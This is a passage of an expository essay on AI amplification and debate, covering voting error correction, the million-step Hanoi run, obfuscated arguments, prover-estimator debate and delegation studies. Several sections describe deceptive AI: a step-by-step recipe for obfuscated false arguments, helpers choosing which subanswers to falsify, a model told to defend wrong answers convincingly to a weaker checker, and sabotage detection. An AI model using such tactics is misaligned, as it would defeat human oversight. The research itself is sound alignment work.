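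Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of votes needed when q is high. Adding up the exact probabilities shows that 13 votes are enough where the formula gives 27. Voting is harder when the replies are free text, because two right answers may not match word for word and someone has to decide which replies agree. If the helper is right less than half the time on a two-option question, voting lowers accuracy. With 27 votes, an accuracy of 40% falls to about 14%.

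### The minimum for yes/no questions

Wrong answers also raise the information limit. The minimum of 20 yes/no questions for finding one candidate in a million assumed reliable replies, which provide up to one bit each. If each reply is wrong with probability 1 − q, it provides at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. At 90% accuracy this is 0.53 bits. An overseer who accepts a 1% chance of failure then needs at least 38 questions instead of 20, however cleverly they choose them. At 60% accuracy each reply provides 0.029 bits, and the minimum is about 680.

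Voting takes many more questions than this limit. Settling each of the 20 halvings by majority at 90% accuracy takes 24 votes per halving by the formula, or 480 in total, and 220 in total by the exact calculation. A better strategy is to keep a probability for every candidate, update them all after each reply, and then ask a question that splits the total probability evenly. This gets close to the minimum because later replies gradually outweigh a wrong early one. But the helper must be able to answer whatever evenly balanced question comes next, the same difficulty that arose with perfect replies.

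### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Paul Christiano described the general problem of turning a helper that usually works into one that works much more often, and called it *reliability amplification*. He thought amplification needed it. If an answer depends on ten copies of the helper and each goes wrong with probability 1%, the combination goes wrong almost 10% of the time, and repeated rounds could make failure almost certain.

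In his model, errors can be worse than slips: a copy is well-behaved with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. He proposed drawing three copies, letting them discuss the question and propose one action each, and having them vote for every action they approve of. The scheme then picks at random among the actions with the most approvals. The probability that two of the three copies are adversaries is only about 3ε², so the important case is a single adversary, which has probability about 3ε. In that case, picking a proposal at random would choose the adversary's a third of the time, so the chance of failure would still be about ε. The scheme helps to the extent that well-behaved copies can recognise good proposals better than chance.

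In the best case, a majority vote among three copies reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε². Suppose each round of amplification combines ten copies, the combination fails if any copy fails, and three such combinations then vote. A helper that fails 1% of the time will fail 2.6% of the time after one round and 13% after two. A helper that starts at 0.1% gets to 0.03% after one round and continues to improve. Above a starting rate of about 0.35%, amplification adds errors faster than voting removes them. Christiano gives a similar condition: for small enough ε, a reduction to something like ε² more than offsets the increase from amplification. If voting only divides the failure rate by a constant, the outcome depends on how much capability each step gains or loses. He thought a favourable balance quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

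Engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts by repeating a calculation and taking the majority answer. Christiano listed reasons why this is harder for a helper that gives advice. One is that an open question, unlike a calculation, may have many right answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of the helper picks one at random. Unless the copies can recognise good answers other than their own, voting cannot reduce the 1% chance of a bad answer.

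Plans are harder still. If three copies have three different good plans, choosing the next action commits the group to one copy's plan. If that copy fails later, the others can't carry on, because they never knew the rest of the plan. To avoid this, the copies would first have to agree on a shared plan. The scheme also fails if the adversary is much cleverer than the others, since it can then bias the discussion without their noticing. Reviewing each other's proposals also leaves the copies less time to work on their own.

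A commenter asked why a helper would fail at random rather than on particular questions. Adding copies doesn't help with questions that make nearly every copy fail. Christiano treated these failures as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. This matters for counting subquestions because the voting formula covers only random failures.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out all the moves themselves succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks.

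Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call. The model received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Instead of collecting a fixed number of votes, the program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

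1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power N gives the chance that all N steps are right, and solving for k shows how big a lead is necessary. If t is the required chance of success,

k = ln(t^(−1/N) − 1)/ln((1 − q)/q),

rounded up. Like v in the majority formula, k grows with the logarithm of N. The average number of votes per step is close to k/(2q − 1). If one call costs c, the whole task therefore costs about

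cNk/(2q − 1).

Stopping early takes far fewer replies, because a few agreeing replies settle most subquestions and only the contested ones need more. The table compares the two rules for 50 subquestions with two options each and a 1% chance of failure.

| Accuracy of one reply | Votes under the majority formula | Required lead k | Average votes with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 426 | 21 | 105 |
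| 75% | 69 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 27 | 4 | 5 |
| 99% | 18 | 2 | 2 |

The cost formula also shows why the steps are so small. If one call covers m steps, its vote counts only when the whole sequence is right, so the cost grows by a factor of 1/qᵐ⁻¹. At 99% accuracy per step, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. The required lead changes only slightly.

The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models compared. Short replies were wrong about once in a thousand steps, and the program required a lead of three votes. At an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three and about 35% with a lead of two. The run produced all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The votes on a step can run in parallel, but the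 steps must run in sequence, so at one second per step the puzzle would take 12 days.

The task suits voting unusually well. Each step has one right answer, so the program can count votes by exact match. The position on the pegs contains everything the next call needs, and the model was about equally accurate however many disks there were. The researchers knew the right move at every step, so they could measure q on a sample of steps before paying for the whole run. Most importantly, the prompt already contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues call this a test of execution rather than insight, and leave most of the work on insight to future research. In amplification, the overseer has to supply the insight. Meyerson and colleagues did report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where copies of the model also proposed how to split the problem and voted on the proposals.

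The puzzle is harsher than most work in one respect, because a single wrong move ruins the solution. A short program could solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues admit, but that doesn't affect what the run shows about error correction. The logarithmic growth in votes held over a million dependent steps, at least when someone had already chosen the steps and the errors were close to independent.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

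Even in this run, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, at most one or two steps should have had both of their first two votes wrong. The number was much higher when the program accepted long or badly formatted replies, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. The program therefore discarded replies that exceeded a length limit or broke the required format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding such replies hardly changed the average accuracy, but it eliminated many of the cases in which two votes on the same step were both wrong.

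This remedy depends on errors leaving visible signs in the reply. When they don't, the voting formula can be badly wrong. Suppose that for each subquestion there is a 1% chance that all copies of the helper make the same mistake, and that they are otherwise perfect. The chance of getting all 50 subquestions right is then 61%, whether each gets one vote or a thousand. The coding agents of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues often failed on the same tasks, so they came much closer to this case than the puzzle did.

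Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote, or using different models, so that the votes share fewer mistakes. Either can help if the mistake comes from a quirk of the wording or of one model's training, but not if every available model has learned the same false belief. In amplification, a shared mistake can also pass to the next helper, because distillation trains that helper on the majority's answers.

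A helper that misleads on purpose is even harder to deal with, since it can choose which subanswers to get wrong. If 10% of the subanswers are false, an overseer who can verify individual ones has a 99% chance of finding a false one after checking 44 at random. If only one of 11,200 is false, and the helper has chosen the one that matters, the overseer has to check nearly all of them to have the same chance of finding it.

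### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate seemed to offer a way around this search, since an opponent who knew which step was false would point to it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters need to break arguments down because a model may reach an answer by a short computation that people can't follow, while the version people could check is too long even for the model to write out. The debaters therefore split the computation into simpler and simpler claims and explore only one path down the tree. This fails when both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which claim is wrong.

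*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that experiments with human debaters revealed the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a large number of steps, a few of which are wrong. The honest debater can only answer that there must be a mistake somewhere. But an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about it. The two situations look almost the same to the judge, because any step the judge checks is right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

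Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Standard tests show that it isn't prime, so the honest debater can argue that it has prime factors by proving that such a test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. They found the arguments about physics problems much harder to tell apart.

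Their recipe for building one of these arguments is simple.

1. Start from the answer that has to be defended.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim is substantial enough to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
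5. Repeat.

If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater has almost certainly assumed something false, and can use it to support the answer without knowing which claim is false.

Barnes and Christiano wrote honest arguments about the same kind of physics question. Two of them had around 30 claims even though less than half of the tree was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

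They concluded that debate may verify arguments too long for an unaided person to understand, but only if the arguments are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to overturn them. If a debater must be able to write out and check the whole argument, debate loses most of the reach that the complexity results implied. They had no fix, and believed that the problem might limit amplification as well. An amplified system can choose a decomposition that includes subquestions the helper can't answer. Judged only by its top-level steps, a tree with this flaw may look just like one that works, and telling them apart may mean expanding the whole tree.

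### Estimating instead of pointing to the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, removes the need for the honest opponent to know where the flaw is. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the debate reaches a subclaim the human can judge.

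Against the RSA-2048 trick, the estimator can give each of the two claims about 50%. Together, these estimates already contradict the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't know where the factors are either. In general, the estimator only needs estimates that the prover can't distinguish from accurate ones, and the proof shows that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can produce them. In the earlier protocols, the honest debater might have had to solve a problem that neither side could solve.

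The guarantee for true claims depends on *stability*. An argument is stable if small changes to the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the conclusion only a little. Suppose an honest prover offers 50 true subclaims and the estimator gives each of them 99%. The conclusion's probability falls to 61% if it needs every subclaim, but only to 99% if it depends on their average. The protocol can therefore reject a true claim whose only support is a long chain of steps that must all hold, such as the million moves of the Hanoi puzzle.

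The protocol avoids being fooled by fragile arguments partly by giving less credit to all of them, including honest ones. For it to accept a true answer, a stable argument for that answer must exist, the prover must be able to find it, and the human must judge the final subclaims correctly. Nobody knows how many important questions have such an argument. One reader who praised the proofs still didn't think they should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes based on decomposition. Proving that a good estimator exists also doesn't show that training would produce one.

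### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Most of these guarantees assume that the person at the end of the chain judges correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when that person sometimes makes mistakes. In its model, the debaters receive a question in each round, propose a yes or no answer, and exchange arguments. A judge then reads the exchange and says which answer the arguments support. The debaters learn from these verdicts and never find out the true answers.

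Let m be the number of wrong answers that the best deterministic strategy can't avoid when every verdict is sound and the two debaters cooperate. Now suppose the judge gives a faulty verdict in k rounds. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, every strategy then gives a number of wrong answers at least proportional to km. They also describe a randomised strategy that gives at most 16km wrong answers on average, so the lower bound can't be raised by more than a constant factor.

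In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess and k of these answers are corrupted, the best methods make about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. The learner's error rate therefore approaches the rate of bad feedback. In debate, the error rate may stay many times higher than the rate of bad feedback. One example has only two possible rules to learn: the answer is always yes, or it is always no. If the judge never errs, the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge errs in a third of the rounds, then in the worst case they do no better than guessing at random.

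These are worst cases on problems the researchers constructed, and they don't predict how often a real system would go wrong. But they are reason to doubt that a judge who is right 99% of the time will train a model that is right about 99% of the time. The same concern applies to amplification whenever developers reward the helper according to an overseer's verdicts, although Lechner and colleagues don't analyse that case.

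### When the answers steer the questions

When the overseer asks subquestions one at a time, a misleading helper can influence the next one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who decides whether to accept a model's claim by checking one detail at a time. Each check has a known upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes it. The person rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does and even if the rounds are not independent. But the bound on each check must hold after every possible conversation history, so an average success rate measured over many conversations is not enough.

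Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. If the schedule violates one requirement, checking a requirement at random finds the violation with probability 1%, whatever the model has said. If the organiser instead chooses checks by following the conversation, the model can steer the conversation away from the violation, and the 1% no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues solve this by fixing, before each round, the probability that the organiser checks a requirement drawn at random from the full list. The organiser can follow the conversation in the other rounds. If half of the rounds are random checks, the required number of rounds roughly doubles.

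That number is large to begin with. Suppose the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict. Even if every check is random, 332 of them have to pass. One botched check is also enough to reject a sound schedule, and the theorem guarantees only a 0.9³³² chance, less than one in a quadrillion, that the organiser does all 332 correctly. Repeating each check and taking a majority would help, but it would take still more work.

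Checks that expose an error anywhere in the claim are far more efficient. To check a claimed product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), you can multiply both sides by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, however large the matrices are. In a worked example, five such checks keep false acceptances below 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort leaves a 6.2% risk that the person makes a mistake and accepts a wrong product. These figures depend on assumptions about human effort that nobody has measured. If multiplying by hand were a little easier, it would also meet the 5% target.

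Zhang and colleagues also ran a looser version with a language model as the checker and no fixed rules for its checks. When they told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the answers. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and asked Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, where they did not tell Sonnet to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones.

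## Whether every hard question can be split into pieces the helper can answer

Even a helper that never makes a mistake is no use if none of the subquestions it can answer brings the overseer closer to answering the hard question. Progress per subanswer then falls to zero while the gap is still too large, as it did for the overseer whose gains shrank by 5% each time. The numbers in that example were made up, but people who have argued about amplification have proposed several reasons why real questions might behave the same way.

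### Obstructions

An obstruction, as paulfchristiano defines it, is a division of all the policies that developers could run into a low group and a high group, such that no policy in the low group, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in the high group. A helper that starts in the low group stays there however many rounds of training it gets, because each round has to end with a policy that the amplified system can match. Whenever some policy is unreachable, an obstruction accounts for it.

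An obstruction is specific to a particular way of amplifying, so giving the overseer a longer day, or giving copies a better way to exchange information, might remove it. Christiano wanted some researchers to look for obstructions and others to look for procedures that get past them. He also suggested asking whether we can even say what good behaviour would be for the policies that amplification can't reach. A commenter, rmoehn, thought this was circular, because sorting policies into low and high already requires an idea of which ones are good.

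In an example from Christiano's appendix, the overseer's brain contains a random function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value is to read the string to the overseer, one bit per second, and wait for the reply. If amplification takes a day, nobody can learn the value for a string longer than 86,400 bits. The low group contains every policy that someone could carry out with a table of f for strings up to that length. Amplifying one of these policies produces another policy in the low group, because the helper needs only the table and the overseer can't use any value outside it within a day. A policy that reports f for strings of 86,401 bits is in the high group, and no number of copies or rounds will produce it from a policy in the low group.

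Some questions about long strings can be split. For example, if f(x) is whether x contains an odd number of ones, two copies of the helper can each take half the string and the overseer can combine their answers. A random function can't be split this way, because its values on shorter strings give no information about its value on a longer one. No subquestion gets the overseer any closer to the answer.

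Whether such an obstruction matters depends on what f represents. If f is only noise, other noise would work just as well. The worst case is that f contains something needed to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an AI system that has it could outcompete one that doesn't.

Knowledge of what people value falls in between, and a person may need far longer than a day to work it out. Christiano didn't think this would be a serious obstacle, because an AI system could still understand that we don't want anything terrible to happen, that we want to stay in control of it, and that it shouldn't fall behind its competitors. It could learn the rest later. Until then it would have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term, but he didn't consider this a catastrophic problem. One commenter disagreed, arguing that computers think so fast that formally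 staying in control might not help much if the system misunderstands what we consider terrible.

### A textbook that no copy understands

The random function is artificial, but Christiano also gives an example that resembles ordinary intellectual work. The task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and the overseer is a person who has one day and has never encountered calculus.

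Christiano approaches the case by asking what happens if you start from a helper that outputs nothing and amplify repeatedly. However many rounds there are, the result is a large number of copies of the overseer, each working for a day. Under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to something very similar to HCH. If no arrangement of these copies can write the textbook, then amplification can't produce a helper that writes it either. (Developers who also train models directly on data, as Christiano considered for translation, would not face the same limit.)

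The obvious way to write the book is for at least one copy to understand general relativity, but a day may be too short for that. If it is, the copies would have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly, although none of them understands it. Christiano said only that this sounds like a hard problem.

Pointers don't obviously help with concepts that are slightly too complicated for any one copy, since they don't give anyone more time to learn. Christiano thought such concepts were the most interesting obstruction to study with people, and that the usual ways of organising collaboration mostly don't address it. His guess about what a ten-level tree could do was more hopeful.

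In theory, a hard question can always be split, because copies of the helper can carry out any program step by step. But to get an excellent textbook this way, somebody would first have to find a program that writes one, and the copies running it would understand neither the program nor the book.

### What counts as a piece

Rafael Harth begins his series of posts on factored cognition by asking how solving a subproblem differs from spending an hour on the whole problem, since you learn something either way. He answers that a subproblem has a short result. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour comes away with many half-formed ideas that no brief message could convey, but someone who works out whether one bishop move is good may need only three words to report that it is terrible.

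On this view, splitting a problem helps because it hides complexity. If three teams each write 300,000 lines of a program and need to know only how their part connects to the other two, the job is far easier than if everyone had to deal with all 900,000 lines at once. An overseer whose helper has no memory and gives short replies has to find pieces whose results are short, and can't just tell the helper to make some progress.

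One commenter gave a counterexample in which two copies each compute a long string and a third combines them by a simple rule. This split seems sensible even though the pieces have long results. The commenter suggested judging a split by the total work it takes, including writing the questions and any repeated computation. Harth replied that you could also split that task by position in the string, which makes the results shorter, but he conceded that his criterion might not be quite right.

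He then built a formal model, which he calls a *cognition space*. It contains every statement a particular person could consider, each with a number for how hard that person finds it to verify. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, plus the claim that together they imply it. That claim has its own difficulty, so a split can fail even if every piece is easy, because the overseer can't verify that the pieces imply the original statement.

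A good explanation of why there are infinitely many prime numbers is that, given any finite set of primes, you can construct a prime that isn't in the set. A debater who knows the proof can offer this explanation at once, but an overseer who doesn't know the proof has to think of asking whether such a construction exists, and many people wouldn't.

In this model, suppose a statement has a million possible explanations, only one of which is easy enough for the person to follow. An ideal debater can search through all of them and present the right one. In amplification, an overseer with time to look at 100 chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Real overseers don't choose at random, and a large tree can recover from many false starts, so the example shows only that the two methods can give different results. Harth concluded that we shouldn't ask whether factored cognition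 works in general, since the answer may be yes for debate and no for HCH.

### Flashes of intuition

Some hard questions seem impossible to split into pieces. Harth's post *Intuition* discusses an example that Rohin Shah gave on a podcast. When people gave the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a very difficult problem, he would immediately see that the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), ask himself which one, and have the answer. Shah said that this doesn't sound very decomposable, and that the scheme would have difficulty with cases that seem to need "magic flashes of intuition".

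Harth replies that intuition isn't a separate way of thinking. You catch a ball without knowing how your brain predicted its path, and the answer to an easy multiplication appears in your head, but we don't call either intuition. We use the word when a result impresses us and we can't explain it afterwards. A mathematician who feels sure that a conjecture is true may credit intuition, then find a short proof two minutes later and cite that instead, even though the proof doesn't change how the belief first arose.

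This makes Ramanujan's ability less mysterious, but his thinking is no easier to split into subquestions. Harth accepts that all thinking is made up of steps whose workings we can't inspect. He calls these steps *cognitive primitives*, a term from a conversation with another forum user, TurnTrout. Ramanujan had primitives that most people couldn't replace with a month of work. People usually acquire such abilities through long experience. If mastering a field takes anything like the often-quoted 10,000 hours, that is 1,250 eight-hour days, and an overseer has only one day. An expert overseer starts with a good set of primitives, but the tree can't add much to it.

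The helper might be able to answer some hard questions without splitting them, and the question loop doesn't require it to explain its subanswers. If it had Ramanujan's ability, it could answer his problems directly. But a helper trained only by distillation has to learn this ability from answers that the overseer and earlier helpers worked out together, so the same difficulty arises one round earlier.

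### Slow thought as decomposition

A stronger defence of amplification is that ordinary careful thought already consists of asking and answering subquestions. To multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. To choose a present for a friend, you ask yourself what her hobbies are or what she has complained about recently. Harth argues that almost any extended thinking looks like this when you pay attention to it. If he is right, a person who thinks for a hundred years and an overseer who delegates for an hour are both decomposing the problem, so decomposition can't be what holds the overseer back.

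But he also finds two differences between them. First, the long thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and every answer can change what to ask next, while the overseer has time to switch only a limited number of times. Second, the overseer receives everything as text. A branch of the tree may involve a thousand hours of work, but the overseer learns only what is in its answer, which can leave out a discovery that matters for the top question because the branch was asked about something else.

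Harth expresses the first difference as a law of progress. The share of what a question requires that one subanswer provides depends on how hard the question is. One good subquestion gets you almost all the way through an easy algebra exercise, but a subquestion about known results on primes gets you almost nowhere on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Harth thinks each subanswer probably adds a fraction c of what you already understand, because people who understand more ask better questions. Under this law, understanding grows by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ after t subquestions.

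This is compounding progress, and the time limit puts a ceiling on it, even though it looked like the best case when only the size of the gap mattered. If c is 10% and the overseer can ask 100 subquestions, understanding grows by a factor of about 13,800. If a long thinker gets only a thousandth as much from each subquestion but considers a million of them, their understanding grows by a factor with 44 digits. Up to the ceiling, copies that receive perfect subanswers can give perfect answers themselves, so the tree works at every level. Above the ceiling, a copy runs out of time even with perfect subanswers, and adding more levels below that copy doesn't help.

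One reply is that the overseer could get help choosing subquestions, for instance by asking another branch how best to approach the problem. Harth doubts that this is enough. He argues that if good subquestions come from having answered earlier ones, finding the ideal list in advance should be about as hard as solving the problem. As evidence, he notes that early posts in his series answered the wrong questions, which he could see only after writing them. People also get stuck, which shouldn't happen if the next useful subquestion were always easy to find.

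Setting aside brute force, Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook on material they didn't know, with each person working for at most 30 minutes. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%. He was more hopeful about debate, where the debaters choose how to split the question and the judge only has to follow the split.

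The ceiling depends on the model's weakest assumption, that c stays the same however good the helper gets. A better helper can answer larger subquestions, and the overseer may learn more from each answer. If c rises with every round of distillation, the ceiling rises too. Harth gives good reasons to think that the overseer's attention will limit the scheme, but the model doesn't show where that limit is.

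### Knowledge that speaks up unasked

A reader of Harth's series objected that understanding doesn't work by reports. In the reader's view, a mind contains a vast number of small processes that mostly stay inactive until a relevant situation triggers them. For example, you can rely on the rough rule that a Python program runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because a file path or a system library will trigger your knowledge of the exceptions. The reader compared this to a meeting in which someone stays quiet until a colleague proposes an idea that failed last week, then speaks up. In factored cognition, each participant gives a report and leaves, so they can't speak up if something they know becomes important later.

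Harth had reached similar conclusions by another route, but he replied that a problem with the method isn't proof that nobody can solve it. The reader agreed and called the objection cautious pessimism. Follow-up messages partly answer the objection because they let the overseer go back to an earlier copy. But the overseer has to realise that the copy knows something relevant, whereas a person at the meeting would have mentioned it without being asked.

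The system could instead show each new subanswer to every earlier copy and ask whether it affects what that copy found. This takes 4,950 checks for 100 subanswers and about 50 million for 10,000. Copies of the helper could do the checks, and the overseer would read only the warnings. The method could still fail if too many warnings are false, or if a copy that saw one small piece can't tell what matters to the whole.

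### Well-meaning parts and the whole

Suppose the copies can write the relativity textbook together without any of them understanding it. It still isn't clear that anyone should want such a system, even if every copy means well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument in a piece that MIRI published with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

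Yudkowsky starts from John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole may hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside can't use Chinese to order the food they like. In the same way, if a large group of people understands something that no member understands, nobody's good intentions apply to it. Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages without knowing the overall picture, which Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

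His test case resembles the textbook. The members start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it, and they have to invent Hessian-free optimization. This technique for training neural networks relies on second derivatives, and no everyday comparison explains it well enough to use. He could see how they might invent it by carrying out, step by step, a program for a powerful AI system, but then they could not tell whether the program was using the technique for good or ill. If the program searched for outputs that the members approve of, he would expect it to find ways of manipulating them.

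Christiano agreed that well-meaning members can carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that amplification works only if it adds capability without adding such a search. But he thought a system goes wrong because of particular optimization pressures, not by default whenever no member sees the whole. He therefore wanted to start with weak helpers free of these pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

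The disagreement is about whether difficult thinking splits into pieces that people can do with understanding. Hubinger's proofs that HCH can solve enormous classes of problems do little to resolve this, because the copies in them carry out the steps of a machine, which is what Yudkowsky fears. Christiano agreed that this was the point of dispute, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He thought people working this way could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

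Yudkowsky also argued that a procedure with no outside measure of success can get no further than its starting material would if given enough time. For example, a Go network might play better the longer it runs, up to a point. You can train a second network to reach that level faster, but without using the rules of the game to determine who won, you can't push it past that point. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that even people who each have little time will eventually reach good enough answers.

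If the members are models that imitate people, a further problem is that an imperfect imitation might not share the person's good intentions. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as playing Go indistinguishably from a particular master is harder than beating him. Christiano accepted that he couldn't count on perfect imitation, and hoped that a stronger, already trusted system could check each new one for harmful side effects. He called that a hard problem in its own right.

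### When the split loses the purpose

Splitting a question can also leave out the reason for asking it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a method called subtask delegation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine pieces on average. It answered each piece and stated its confidence. People recruited online answered the pieces where its confidence was below 0.8. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer, so the model did most of the overseer's job.

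They tried this on the 191 questions the model was least confident about and reported results for 122 of them. The table gives the number of right answers, with a majority vote deciding the human answers.

| Type of question | Questions | People unassisted | With delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading comprehension on long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
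| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation helped with both factual and reading questions, but for different reasons. On the factual questions, almost half of the pieces went to people, and the combination did better than either people or the model alone. On the reading questions, only 0.5% of the pieces went to people, and delegation did no better than the model alone.

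Delegation got every question about detecting deception wrong. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues call this a gain of zero points, which understates the failure, because unassisted people were right on nine of the 17. They traced the failure to how the model had divided the conversations. If an assistant was giving gardening advice, the pieces were about gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was what the evaluation tested. With 17 items in three datasets, the exact rate means little, but the explanation doesn't depend on it. The study also suggests another limit, since its raters were not experts and splitting a graduate-level science question may still leave pieces that a layperson can't answer.

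An overseer who writes the subquestions knows their purpose and would be less likely to forget it at the first split, but the helper receives only the subquestion. If an assistant is using a conversation about gardening to draw out personal information, a copy of the helper that checks one piece of advice will still correctly report that the advice is sound. Each message can pass inspection when the deception lies in how the messages fit together. Adding the purpose to every subquestion would help, though it makes the questions longer and gives each copy more to judge.

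In later experiments that build on this study, Shi and colleagues used a similar form of delegation that states the overall objective and explains how each piece bears on it. Accuracy did not collapse on deception tasks. On one dataset, committees of three were right 48.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% without help. On SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent may be sabotaging its task, they were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% without help. Gemini, which did the splitting, also scored 71.7% on SHADE-Arena when it worked alone. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, and Shi and colleagues did not establish that raters were assigned to conditions at random, so the improvement may not come from stating the purpose.

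Keeping the purpose in view did not help the raters catch the model's mistakes either. Their accuracy on detailed household robot plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

In one example, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a person asking about harmful effects of music. The person had preferred the reply that ended by mentioning a film, and all three unassisted raters chose it too. For the assisted raters, Gemini had already filled in three pieces with 100% confidence: that the person's message did not mention a film, that the reply therefore contained an irrelevant reference, and that the other reply was better overall. The third piece was the original question itself, already answered. All three assisted raters chose the other reply. Neither group could see the earlier conversation, where the film may have come up.

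## What experiments have measured about progress per subquestion

To find out which progress law holds, researchers would have to give an overseer the same hard questions with one subanswer, then two, then three, and measure how much each addition helps. In the closest experiments, models ask the subquestions, and most of these experiments try only a few subquestions or one way of splitting a question.

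Researchers can't observe the gap either. They record accuracy, the share of questions the system gets right, which can follow a quite different curve from the gap. Suppose each subanswer removes 2 from the gap and the tolerance is 1. If 100 questions start with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 100, each further subanswer brings roughly two more within the tolerance, and accuracy climbs steadily. If all 100 start with a gap of 100, accuracy stays at zero for 49 subquestions and jumps to 100% at the fiftieth. So a law that fits accuracy may not hold for any single question.

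### Early tests

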